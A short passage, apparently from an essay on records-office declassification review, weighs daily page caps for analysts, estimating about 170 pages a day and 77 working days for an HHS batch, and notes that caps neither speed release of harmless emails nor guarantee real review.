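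In a records office, a cap would at least show how much time real review takes. At the estimated speeds, an analyst who spends six hours a day reading pages and checking boxes can handle about 170 pages, so the HHS batch would occupy one person for 77 working days. That pace may be right for files that name informants, but it would keep millions of harmless old White House emails closed. A cap also doesn't ensure that analysts check the pages, since they can still approve all 170 in far less than six hours.
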